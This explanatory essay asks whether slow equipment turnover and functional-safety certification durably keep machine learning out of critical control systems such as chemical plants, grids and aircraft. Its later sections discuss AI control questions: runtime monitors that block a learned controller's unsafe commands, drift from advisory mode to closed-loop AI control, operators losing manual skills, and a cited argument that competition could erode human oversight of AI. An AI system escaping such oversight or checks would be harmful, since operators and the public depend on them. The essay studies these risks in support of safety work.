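# Slow equipment replacement and safety certification as limits on machine learning in critical control systems

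## How critical equipment is controlled and protected

Power grids, water works, pipelines, chemical plants, nuclear stations and aircraft all run on industrial control systems. Sensors take physical measurements, a computer calculates the response, and a valve, switch or motor carries it out. Engineers call this operational technology, to distinguish it from office information technology. Machine learning, meaning software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, is used in these settings mainly to forecast, detect faults and advise, and rarely controls equipment directly. Long-lasting equipment, cautious operators and the need to certify systems that prevent accidents all slow its adoption. Some people who worry about advanced AI find this reassuring, but whether they should depends a good deal on how a plant's systems fit together.

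### From the valve to the control room

A pressure vessel in a chemical plant may be a steel tank that separates a mixture of gas and liquid, which leave through separate pipes. If an outlet shuts while the mixture keeps coming in, pressure builds, and a tank that bursts can release a cloud of gas that explodes. *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (Lundteigen, 2026), uses a vessel of this kind as a worked example.

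The lowest layer consists of the devices that touch the process, here a pressure sensor and a valve on the outlet. A controller in the layer above compares the measured pressure with a target, the set point, and opens or closes the valve to reduce the difference, usually by a short formula that an engineer has tuned. NIST, the US standards institute, describes a typical installation in its 2023 guide to operational technology security as having many such control loops, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. Some loops are nested, so that the result of one becomes the set point of another. The loops that hold the plant at its set points make up the basic control system.

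Operators often choose the set points, but many plants also have supervisory optimisation, software above the basic control system that picks set points or schedules, usually to save money or energy. It might raise the vessel's target pressure by a fraction of a bar, because gas that leaves at higher pressure needs less compression downstream. Operators work in a control room, where they watch screens, answer alarms, overrule the software and, if necessary, work the valve by hand.

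CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies, sorts uses of AI into a similar hierarchy. Predictive models belong mostly to the plant levels, where they flag failing equipment and suggest maintenance. Large language models belong mostly to the business offices above. But the agencies also note that some modern controllers, at the bottom of the hierarchy, already run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state.

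### The layers that stand apart

In addition to the equipment described so far, critical systems have protection layers, which are independent means of keeping a fault from becoming a disaster once control has failed. In the companion chapter *Safety Instrumented Systems*, Lundteigen (2026) describes the order in which they act as pressure rises in a vessel or pipe. A sound design may let the pressure fall back by itself. If it doesn't, the basic control system tries to lower the pressure, and if that fails, an alarm sounds and an operator steps in. At a higher threshold, an automatic shutdown system closes valves to cut off the flow. If that fails or comes too late, a mechanical relief valve opens and sends the gas to a flare, where it burns. If the vessel still leaks, gas detectors trigger an emergency shutdown that removes ignition sources. Firefighting and evacuation follow.

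The layers add little protection unless they fail separately. Engineers call a single fault that disables several supposedly independent channels a common-cause failure, and much of the design effort goes into avoiding it. The shutdown system on the vessel therefore has its own pressure sensor and logic, separate from those of the basic control system. Norwegian offshore rules require two independent levels of process protection, and plants usually meet them with an electronic shutdown system and a relief valve, which opens by mechanical force without electronics. The layers are seldom fully independent. An operator often responds to an alarm through the screens of the same control system that has just failed to hold the pressure, and Lundteigen concedes that those two layers overlap.

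A relief valve in a chemical plant contains no software, so machine learning can't be part of that layer of protection, though it can affect how often the valve has to open.

### Advising and acting

In advisory mode, software recommends an action and a person decides whether to take it. In closed-loop control, a machine measures the process and acts on it without a person approving each action. The vessel's pressure controller has always worked this way, and NIST points out that people often can't act fast or regularly enough to do the job themselves. Closed-loop control by a learned controller would be new. Such a controller's behaviour comes from training, and no engineer can read it off as a formula.

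A learned controller could act with or without a person watching. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024), a set of slides for control engineers, makes a similar distinction using a three-level scale from the European aviation regulator. AI assists people at the first level, works jointly with them at the second and operates autonomously at the third.

Moving from advice to action under supervision is a bigger change than it may seem, even though a person is still watching. Suppose the software wrongly concludes that the outlet valve should close. In advisory mode, the mistake appears on a screen and nothing happens until somebody agrees to it. In closed-loop control, the valve closes first. If the pressure would then reach the shutdown threshold in two minutes, the person has that long to notice, work out what is wrong and step in. CISA and the other agencies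 that issued its guidance urge caution with AI that directly influences control because trouble can escalate before operators know of it.

HSE, the British safety regulator, expects designers of chemical plants to assume that an operator who has to respond to a dangerous condition will fail about one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. Designers may claim one in a hundred if they take exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Both figures are for operators who have an alarm to prompt them. Someone supervising a learned controller could well do worse if it drifts into odd behaviour without setting off an alarm.

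The CISA guidance warns that even in advisory mode, operators who rely on AI may miss what it misses and lose the skill of running the plant by hand. If an operator approves every recommendation out of habit, the system is close to closed-loop control, though no one decided it should be. The agencies' voluntary guidance still recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop and keeping a way to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation.

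### Functional safety and its four grades

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly when needed. A shutdown system that closes a valve when it senses high pressure contributes to functional safety, while a thick steel wall contributes only to safety in general. The main international standard for functional safety is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and most industries have derived their own versions of it.

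The standard grades each safety function by a safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4. How engineers express the grade depends on how often the function has to work. For a function that has to act no more than about once a year, like the vessel's shutdown, the measure is the chance that it fails when called on. For one that has to act more often, or all the time, counting failures per call makes little sense, and the measure is the rate of dangerous failures per hour. Lundteigen gives these bands:

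| SIL | Rarely used: chance of failure per demand | Frequently or continuously used: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 |

A safety function that runs continuously would fail dangerously about once in 11 years at the highest failure rate allowed for SIL 1, and about once in 11,000 years at the highest rate allowed for SIL 4.

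Lundteigen's vessel shows where a grade comes from. Suppose the outlet valve closes unexpectedly once a year, and the owner will accept a dangerous overpressure no more than once in a thousand years. The layers between them have to cut the frequency a thousandfold. If the relief valve fails one time in ten, it supplies a factor of ten, and the shutdown function has to supply the remaining hundred:

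1 per year × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 per 1,000 years

A failure chance of one in a hundred falls on the line between SIL 1 and SIL 2, so the designers choose SIL 2, the stricter grade. The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. It also starts from how often the outlet valve closes, which the protection layers don't affect. If the valve closed twice a year instead of once, the dangerous event would happen twice as often, even if the shutdown function and the relief valve worked just as well.

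Failure-rate calculations account well for worn-out sensors and stuck valves but poorly for design mistakes, so a higher safety integrity level (SIL) also brings stricter rules for hardware, programming and the procedures people follow. However, Lundteigen notes that SIL 4 equipment tends to be complicated, expensive to maintain and more likely to stop production when nothing is wrong. Process plants mostly use several layers of protection at SIL 1 or 2. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, give protecting a pipeline from overpressure as a typical use of SIL 3. Railway signalling needs SIL 4 because little else would prevent a collision after a wrong signal.

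The basic control system normally has no SIL. The usual method of adding up protective layers lets designers credit it with at most a tenfold cut in risk, and with none if the control system caused the problem. Under a similar HSE rule, anyone who claims that a control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours is relying on it for safety and must treat it as a safety system. The strict rules apply only to systems treated this way, and the current (2010) edition of IEC 61508 excludes AI from them.

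### The same levels on a grid and in an aircraft

The protective relay is the power grid's closest equivalent to the vessel's shutdown system. It senses a fault on a line and opens a circuit breaker to disconnect that line. NIST's guide classes relays among devices that usually have enough local programming to act without instructions from the control centre. Substation controllers run the switches and other equipment on site. Control room software collects readings from the field every few seconds or every minute, shows them to operators and sends out new set points. Above that, market dispatch works out which power stations should produce how much and at what cost. This is similar to the vessel's supervisory optimisation, but on a far larger scale.

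A chemical plant can generally reach a safe state by stopping, but a power grid can't rely on disconnecting equipment in the same way. Disconnecting a line protects that line but shifts its power to other lines, so a series of individually sensible disconnections can end in a blackout. NIST describes a possible chain of failures in which a failed communications link leads to the loss of a large generating unit, the imbalance spreads, and the resulting outage disrupts refineries, pipelines and water treatment.

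An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its safe state, in Lundteigen's list, is to keep flying to the nearest suitable airport. The levels of control are still recognisable: computers that move the control surfaces, an autopilot that holds height and heading, a flight management computer that chooses speeds and routes partly to save fuel, and two pilots. But there is no separate shutdown system to take over. In *System Reliability Theory*, Rausand lists fly-by-wire, the electronic link between the pilot's controls and the surfaces on the wings and tail, as a safety system alongside the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. Unlike the shutdown system, fly-by-wire works continuously. According to NTNU teaching material, a dangerous failure in a continuous system causes a hazardous event almost at once, whereas a shutdown system can be broken for months without consequence until it is needed.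 Aviation therefore can't leave ordinary control lightly regulated and put its effort into a separate layer, as a chemical plant can, and it grades software on its own scale, the design assurance levels.

### Where the slowness comes from

The simplest cause of delay is the equipment's long service life. NIST puts the life of control equipment at 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, against three to five for office computers, and Lundteigen gives safety systems 15 to 30 years, with some upgrades along the way. A controller installed in 2026 may well still be working in 2041, on a processor that was not designed to run a neural network. Utilities and plant owners are also cautious about changing software, because stopping a process interrupts production and carries risk. The supplier and the operator both test an update first, and the owner plans the outage days or weeks ahead. The CISA guidance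 advises owners to check whether an established technology already does the job before they turn to AI. Certification adds further delay. Manufacturers of safety equipment usually have an outside body such as TÜV or Exida certify it against IEC 61508, and the plant owner must then keep the evidence up to date for as long as the system runs. Replacing one pressure sensor with another that has a different measuring range can be enough to reopen the original hazard analysis.

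The causes of this slowness may not last equally long, and they affect some parts of the plant more than others. Equipment wears out, and its replacement may come with machine learning built in. Owners may also change their minds, or governments the rules. Certification constrains the shutdown system most and hardly affects the software that picks the vessel's set point, even though the set point determines how close to its limit the vessel runs all day. A learned optimiser might need little more than a server and a connection to the control system, with no valve or controller replaced. Adoption may therefore not stay slow, and may not be slow where it needs to be.

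## The case that the slowness is a lasting safeguard

Slow adoption can protect critical systems for good only if its causes outlast improvements in AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main causes will. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and they distinguish between inventing new methods, building products and deciding to use them. They argue that in safety-critical work, use trails product development by decades. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. A critic of the essay, writing in the LessWrong post *ai is not normal technology*, still credits them with a good point about slow diffusion in safety-critical domains.

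Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still hold this view, though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They write that slowness can allow time to shape a technology's effects, but they object to people who make the status quo a goal. The earlier guide gives air traffic control, stuck with equipment from the middle of the last century, as an example of the drawbacks of inertia. Narayanan and Kapoor also look mostly to auditing, monitoring and fail-safes for safety.

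The claim that the slowness is itself a dependable protection therefore goes further than their account of adoption. It adds that the people who approve a learned controller will answer for its failures and have little to gain from it, and that nobody can prove the controller safe by testing.

### Who answers for a failure

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that companies, including steamboat operators, mine owners and early aircraft makers, have often competed by cutting corners on safety because the harm fell on other people. This stopped once regulators made the companies answerable for the harm through inspections, standards or liability. Among modern self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious, while Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind after it lost its licence. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety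 caused much of the difference in success. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from a handful of companies, and they leave open how much Tesla's approach, which they consider aggressive, will hurt it.

Liability works like this only if someone can trace the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where investigators can usually attribute a crash to a product, with social media, where researchers still dispute what the recommendation algorithms did. A chemical plant is closer to transport. If the pressure vessel described earlier bursts a month after its owner installs a learned controller, investigators will look at the controller first, and the engineer who approved it will have to defend that decision without a formula to justify it. An engineer who kept the old controller would not be in that position. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, observe more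 generally that organisations hesitate to build AI deeply into core processes when it is unclear who is responsible.

This premise is weaker for a power grid, where several companies may share the blame for a blackout. It also depends on law and contract, since a supplier can offer to carry the liability and a legislature can cap it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect governments to have little reason to compete by lowering safety standards, because accidents mostly hurt people nearby. They cite nuclear power, which faced a backlash in many countries over local fears and had no equivalent of the weapons race. But they leave military AI out of their analysis, and they accept that a government in a great-power conflict could in theory tolerate more accidents at home.

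### Small gains and large losses

Critical plants already have good automatic control. Narayanan and Kapoor note that where a task needs more than human speed, as in a nuclear reactor, engineers are good at building narrow automatic tools for the fast part while people stay in charge of the whole. A learned controller can therefore add only the gains that a well-tuned conventional one has not already achieved.

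A small added risk of a burst can outweigh the money a learned controller saves. Suppose, using invented figures, that the controller would save a million dollars a year on the vessel and that a burst would cost a billion. It would then lose money on average if it raised the yearly chance of a burst by more than one in a thousand. The owner would have to know that the added risk is well below that, and the manager who signs the approval would receive little of the saving.

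Operators have more to gain from machine learning in supervisory optimisation, which can save a good deal of energy across a large site. If the shutdown system and relief valve are independent of the optimiser, most of its mistakes will only reduce production. The premise that operators gain little from machine learning holds best for shutdown systems and flight controls, where the software saves no fuel and a failure may kill people.

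### How many clean hours a proof takes

The argument from testing is the hardest to counter because it rests on arithmetic. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, and *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, by Littlewood and Strigini, both set it out in 1993.

Suppose a controller fails dangerously at random, at a constant rate of r failures per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without a failure is e^(−rT). A tester who has seen T clean hours wants to rule out a rate of r or worse. If the rate were that bad, a clean run of that length would have had a chance of at most e^(−rT), so the tester keeps going until that chance is small enough. For a confidence of C, the time needed is

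T = −ln(1 − C) / r

At 99% confidence the numerator is about 4.6. The table applies this fraction to the highest failure rate allowed at each safety integrity level for functions in continuous use. The last row shows the limit that US aviation rules set for catastrophic failures in airliners.

| Dangerous failures per hour | Where the limit applies | Clean hours needed | On one unit | On 1,000 units |
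|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | SIL 1 | 460,000 | 53 years | 19 days |
| 0.000001 | SIL 2 | 4.6 million | 526 years | 6 months |
| 0.0000001 | SIL 3 | 46 million | 5,260 years | 5 years |
| 0.00000001 | SIL 4 | 460 million | 52,600 years | 53 years |
| 0.000000001 | Airliners, catastrophic failures | 4.6 billion | 526,000 years | 526 years |

These are best cases because they assume no failures during the test. A single failure raises the 4.6 to about 6.6, even if the controller is as good as its maker believes. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even the airliner limit leaves roughly one chance in ten of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

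Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester would wait, on average, for the first failure of a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights. The wait is about 1.14 million years with one unit on test and 114 years with 10,000. They added that makers of such systems can rarely afford to test more than ten.

The owner of a pressure vessel would need about 4,600 plant-years of operation without a burst to show, from that record alone, that the controller adds less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a burst each year.

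Littlewood and Strigini examined how far a tester's prior trust in a design can reduce the hours of testing needed. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that the next 1,000 will also be free of failure, so reaching even odds on a billion hours takes a billion hours of failure-free testing. If the test lasts a thousand hours and the target is a million, nearly all the confidence has to come from what the tester believed at the start. A developer's record helps only modestly, since by their formula a method that has succeeded ten times out of ten still has about one chance in twelve of falling short on the eleventh product.

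### Why the obvious shortcuts fail

One shortcut is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which removing six bugs cut one program's failure rate to less than one input in a thousand. Projecting the trend, they found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the airliner standard, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Testing exposes the easy faults early, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

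Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of the software and let the versions vote, as they do with duplicate hardware. This works only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini say one reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Two neural networks trained on the same plant data would probably have similar blind spots.

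Testing can't reveal the overlap either. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, Butler and Finelli note, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers would conclude that the versions were independent.

### What a regulator can waive

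No regulator can shorten these times, but a regulator can decide not to require the proof. Butler and Finelli called it a "terrible bind" that engineers must either relax the reliability requirement or give up measuring whether software meets it.

Aviation authorities gave up on measuring software errors. The industry guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical limit for them, on the ground that no available method could support one, and prescribes good development practice instead. *Design for Validation*, a paper on flight-critical electronics, reports that the British Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, whose flight depends on digital systems, although its head of avionics admitted that the authority couldn't fully verify the software.

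British nuclear guidance, by contrast, did not let designers assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate safety mechanisms to reach a stricter target. The general standard, IEC 61508, is somewhere in between. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

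This history weakens the claim that the statistics alone will keep learned controllers out, since they didn't keep conventional software out of airliners. In place of the missing proof, regulators accepted evidence about how people had written and checked the code. A learned controller offers much less of that evidence because its behaviour comes from training. The barrier at the top grades therefore consists of the statistics and the regulators' refusal, so far, to accept another kind of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, described relaxing a requirement as a socio-political decision about acceptable risk, and governments can make such decisions quickly.

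### Where the barrier wears away

The table also shows that weaker reliability claims need much less operating time to support. In about six months, a supplier with 1,000 units in the field can support a claim of one dangerous failure per million hours. The same supplier needs under three weeks to support a claim of one per 100,000 hours, which is the lowest failure rate the British rule lets designers claim for an ordinary control system. So the proof is easiest to supply for the basic control system, which the safety standards also regulate least.

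Systems that make decisions slowly are also easier to test. Butler and Finelli's calculations assume a controller that responds ten times a second. If a system makes one decision an hour and a tester can check each in a tenth of a second, the average wait for a first failure at the airliner standard falls from 1.14 million years to about 32. For one decision a day, it is 16 months. Butler and Finelli thought this was of little use, because slow systems usually do more computing per decision and somebody must also work out the right answer each time. But much supervisory optimisation is this slow, and may choose set points only a few times a day. By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. By then they doubted the simulator itself, and whether the test could recognise a wrong answer. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical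 limit on what engineers can show, since that depends on the system and the evidence available.

People who certify equipment are less optimistic. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Braband of the railway equipment maker Siemens Mobility and Schäbe of the certifier TÜV Rheinland, puts the requirement at 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1, which is stricter than the figure in the table, and 300 million for SIL 4. In their experience, such totals are hard to accumulate.

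One reason is that hours of failure-free operation count only if the units and their surroundings stay much the same. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a repair can introduce a new fault, that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the software, and that only another long run without failure can restore full confidence. They also stressed that a program's reliability is specific to the environment it runs in. Learned models are especially exposed to both problems. Retraining can change a model's behaviour everywhere at once, so the old hours may be little evidence about the new version. *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (Lee, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on one machine, production line or factory often perform poorly on another.

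How much protection this gives depends on the size of the fleet. If a maker replaces its model every three months and restarts the count each time, it needs about 2,100 units to show a failure rate below one per million hours before the next version arrives. For the SIL 4 limit it needs about 210,000. Makers of home batteries or solar inverters could plausibly have that many units in service. If the units share a region, though, their hours are weaker evidence than the total suggests, because three months of operation could cover a mild spring and no heatwave. Large refineries and chemical plants are few and differ from one another, so a learned controller trained for one of them may never build up enough comparable hours to support even a modest claim.

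## The case that the slowness only buys time

People who hold the opposite view agree that learned controllers are entering critical plants slowly. They argue that plants will eventually overcome the obstacles, because the obstacles stay the same while plants face daily pressure to save money and effort.

### How organisations drift towards the edge

Jens Rasmussen, in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), drew on decades of research at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory to explain why safe organisations become unsafe without anyone deciding that they should. He pictured work as a space with three edges. Beyond one the company goes broke, beyond another the staff have more work than they can bear, and beyond the last the work is no longer safe. Rules never cover every situation, so people constantly try small variations, which he compared to the random movement of gas molecules.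 But managers reward variations that save money and staff prefer those that save effort, and both pressures push work towards the edge of safety.

Suppose the shutdown system on the pressure vessel acts at 10 bar and the owner runs the vessel at 8. Somebody raises the set point to 8.2 to save on compression, nothing bad happens, and a year later it is 8.4. Meanwhile the short-staffed maintenance team puts off a test of the shutdown valve by a few months. Each step is reasonable, and probably nobody sees both. If the late tests raise the shutdown system's chance of failure from one in a hundred to one in fifty, the vessel will have a dangerous overpressure once in 500 years instead of once in 1,000, and the control room will look the same as before. For this reason Rasmussen thought layered defences were "likely to degenerate systematically through time" wherever cost pressure dominates.

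His main example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Different parts of the shipping business had added equipment to the ship, let too many passengers on, put the crew under time pressure and changed how the ship docked. He read court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl the same way, and people often describe the Boeing 737 MAX crashes in similar terms.

These cases all ended in disaster, so they don't show how many organisations felt the same pressure and stayed well within safe limits. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift, but the simulation is built on Rasmussen's assumptions. It supports the logic of his model and doesn't show how common or how fast the drift is in real plants.

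Rasmussen also thought people could resist the drift. He expected safety campaigns to work only as long as someone keeps them up, and extra safety margin to get used up. He preferred to make the safety limit visible, and thought engineers could already do this for power and process plants, where risk analysis can state the conditions for safe operation. Drift should therefore be easier to resist at a pressure vessel with a marked shutdown pressure than at a ferry company. A learned controller would make the limit somewhat harder to see, because no gauge in the control room shows how far the plant has moved from the conditions in the training data.

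### Competition and the handover of control

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about AI and whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power, because each institution has its own reasons to replace people. Companies that insist on strict human oversight would lose ground to companies that let AI decide. Kulveit and colleagues expect legal limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, since the more value a limit sacrifices, the more a company gains by getting around it. A country that keeps its limits may also fall behind one that drops them.

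Kulveit and colleagues mention infrastructure only in passing, as something that an economy run for machines might stop maintaining for people, and they don't discuss the control of physical plants. Some of their reasoning fits such plants poorly. They describe AI as nearly free of the rules that burden human labour, but in a shutdown system the rules restrict a learned controller far more than a human operator. Competitive pressure also varies by industry. A refinery or an airline can lose business to a cheaper rival, while a town's water utility usually can't. Power companies are under pressure from rising electricity demand and the way utilities earn money. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

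Anticipatory disinvestment, as Kulveit and colleagues call it, is the part of their argument that best fits critical plants. Once a company expects machines to take over a task, it has less reason to train people for it and people have less reason to learn it, so the skill can start to disappear before the machines arrive.

### From advice to control

Under these pressures, a plant could move from advisory mode to closed-loop control without taking any step that looks rash.

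Suppose that 20 similar plants install a learned adviser that recommends a set point every hour, and that after two years none of its roughly 350,000 recommendations has been dangerous. For 40 plant-years without a dangerous recommendation, the formula in the previous section gives 99% confidence that the adviser makes one less than about once in nine years at each plant. Suppose also that each dangerous recommendation, if carried out, would test the protection layers just as an unexpected closing of the vessel's outlet valve does. Letting the software act would then raise the number of such events from one a year to at most about 1.1, and a dangerous overpressure would come once in about 900 years instead of 1,000. A manager could defend that increase in risk, and operators who have clicked "accept" thousands of times may feel that they are only slowing things down.

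The software's advisory record is weaker evidence than it looks. When an operator refuses a recommendation, nobody finds out what it would have done. Leaving out the refusals can make the software look better than it is, because the operator may have screened out its bad advice. An analyst can correct for this by counting each refusal as a possible failure, but only if the plant logged the refusals with reasons. Two quiet years may also contain few of the upsets in which advice matters most.

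After the handover, operators run the plant by hand only when the software is off. If they work for 30 years and their ages are evenly spread, a third of those who learned to run it by hand will have left within ten years, and their replacements will have learned to supervise the software. The manual fallback that CISA and its partner agencies recommend may still be documented, but the owner would have to retrain a crew before relying on it. By then it costs more to go back than to carry on, so people who hold this view think the delay could end for good at a plant without anyone noticing. An owner could prevent this by drilling operators on a simulator, as airlines do with pilots, if willing to pay for a skill that the plant rarely uses.

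### Cheaper certification

This path takes machine learning into supervisory optimisation and the basic control system, where certification matters least. The argument extends to shutdown systems and flight controls only if AI makes certification cheap.

Much of the work of certification is writing and cross-checking. Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026), in *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*, split the cost of certifying car electronics into failure analysis, verification, approval of the programming tools, tests that inject faults, the assessor's audit, and repeating the work after updates. They match AI methods to several of these items but measure no savings. According to Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, some vendors and consultants claim that AI can cut certification effort by 60 to 80%. If the assessor's own work makes up a fifth of the cost,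 AI would have to remove three quarters of everything else to save 60%, and all of it to save 80%. The upper claim looks implausible unless assessors change how they work.

Models are already good at drafting ordinary control software. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, built at the equipment maker ABB, that turns written plant requirements into control diagrams. Such work can take a team of ten engineers more than a year for a mid-sized plant. On 65 test cases the system made 98.6% of the connections correctly, and the paper estimates that it saves 94 to 96% of the labour. ABB is building it into its commercial tools. The paper's worked example, part of a fertiliser plant, has 32 connections. If errors occurred independently at the test rate, about one in three diagrams of that size would contain at least one, so an engineer still has to check them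 all. The result also covers only programming, and safety certification adds a great deal of work.

Judging danger is harder for the models. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on hazard analyses that certified engineers had made for real car projects, all about a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. The models were nearly perfect at naming who was at risk but poor at choosing the safety grade, which in cars runs from A to D, with a separate label for hazards that need no special measures. On a scale from 0 to 1 that counts rare grades as heavily as common ones, the best model scored 0.261. When the models were asked to write out their reasoning first, the share of hazards needing a grade that they labeled as needing no special measures rose from 15% to 41%.

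Chemical plants use a method called HAZOP, in which a team goes through the plant section by section and asks what happens if flow, pressure or temperature goes wrong. Siddique cites a test in which only 19 to 37% of the scenarios that four leading models produced for this task were valid, and another study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT listed. Both used older models. Results are a little better for safety cases, which are structured arguments with evidence that a system is safe enough. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) reports a 2025 comparison that found AI-written safety cases "relatively good" but not good enough to certify critical systems without people. Models may help more with traceability, which means linking each requirement to the code and tests that meet it. *TraceLLM* (2026) describes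 this work as laborious and error-prone when people do it.

The strongest evidence that certification could become cheaper comes from mathematical proof. Engineers can state what a program must do in a formal language and prove that it always does so, and a small, trusted program then checks every step. Until recently, the proofs took so much expert time that they were impractical for most projects. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, let Claude Opus 4.7 try each theorem up to 30 times, with the checker's error messages as feedback. Without expert help, it proved all 4,257 theorems in the core of Iris, a framework for verifying programs whose parts run at the same time. Earlier systems had proved between 12 and 48% of the theorems in easier collections. The checker rejects any wrong proof, so engineers don't have to trust the model.

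Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, had an agent write a program that imitates a simple processor and prove its core correct. The agent took 30 minutes. The program then ran for 12 hours on 98 million test inputs without crashing. However, the proof doesn't cover the code that connects the core to the rest of the computer. The agent also wrote the formal statements that it proved, so those statements could be wrong. If a shutdown program is proved to stop the inflow at 10 bar but the vessel needs it to stop at 9, the proof won't reveal the error.

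Both results concern general software. For programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that run plants, *SemaPLC* (2026) describes an agent whose code must pass automatic checks before it counts as finished. It also notes that engineers have already applied one kind of automatic proof to industrial-sized programs. *PLCWorld* (2026) tests AI-written control programs on a simulated plant, because a program can pass its software tests and still move the equipment wrongly.

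None of this proves a learned controller safe. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report from a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, describes such controllers as difficult to verify formally. Faster paperwork also does not reduce the hours of failure-free running calculated in the previous section. Easier proofs could still help indirectly. Engineers could put a short conventional program between the learned controller and the valve to block any command that would take the pressure past a limit, and have a model prove that program correct. The certifier would then need to trust only the short program, its sensor and the choice of limit. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025), which discusses monitors of this kind, says that certification rules would have to change before evidence gathered while a system runs could fully count.

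### What the assessor has to accept

Evidence that takes less work to produce speeds up certification only if the assessor accepts it, and an assessor has reason to be wary. Siddique argues that an engineer who starts from an AI's list of hazards mostly checks that list and spends little time looking for what is missing. If the engineer does find another hazard, its absence from the AI's list makes it easier to drop. Managers see a first draft appear in minutes and shorten the schedule. In a worked example, an engineer alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI alone finds 65%. An engineer who reviews the AI's list in the shortened time finds 68%. If the engineer does the analysis first and then asks the AI what is missing, together they find 90%.

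Siddique makes clear that these figures come from assumed values, and the size of the loss depends on those values. The direction is believable because it is another case of Rasmussen's drift, this time in the office that is supposed to keep operations within safe limits. The two hazard lists may look identical, so an assessor can't tell from the document which way the engineer worked and would have to ask how the team divided the work with the AI. Today's rules for approving software tools don't cover that.

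Assessors could use AI too. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) tests models as reviewers of safety cases, which can run to several hundred pages. But if the applicant and the assessor rely on similar models, both may miss the same hazard, which would be a common-cause failure. Certifiers are at least interested, as the programme of exida's June 2026 symposium included a talk on using AI for safety engineering with a person in the loop. They are still a long way from accepting AI-made evidence for a shutdown system, though governments that want faster licensing could press them to accept it.

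### What would count against it

There is good evidence that models can draft control programs and prove ordinary code correct. Three other claims are extrapolations from incentives: that assessors will accept AI-made evidence with little human work, that owners will give closed-loop control to models with good advisory records, and that the change will be hard to reverse.

The argument also needs a date, because the claim that slowness only buys time can't be wrong if the delay can be any length. A 40-year delay would be a safeguard for most people. A fair test might be ten years. If by 2036 many owners have long, clean advisory records and would make money by closing the loop, but still require a person to approve each action, the path from advice to control is much weaker than it looks. If operators' hours of manual practice hold steady, that would count against the claim that the change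 can't be undone. If certifying a shutdown system still takes as long and costs as much after years of AI drafting, the assessor was the bottleneck.

The drift can be tested sooner, because plants can record how often their shutdown systems act, how many safety tests are overdue and how close to the limit they run. If those numbers hold steady through several years of rising cost pressure, Rasmussen's model describes these plants poorly.

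## Two other views: that automation goes round the slow parts, and that delay costs safety

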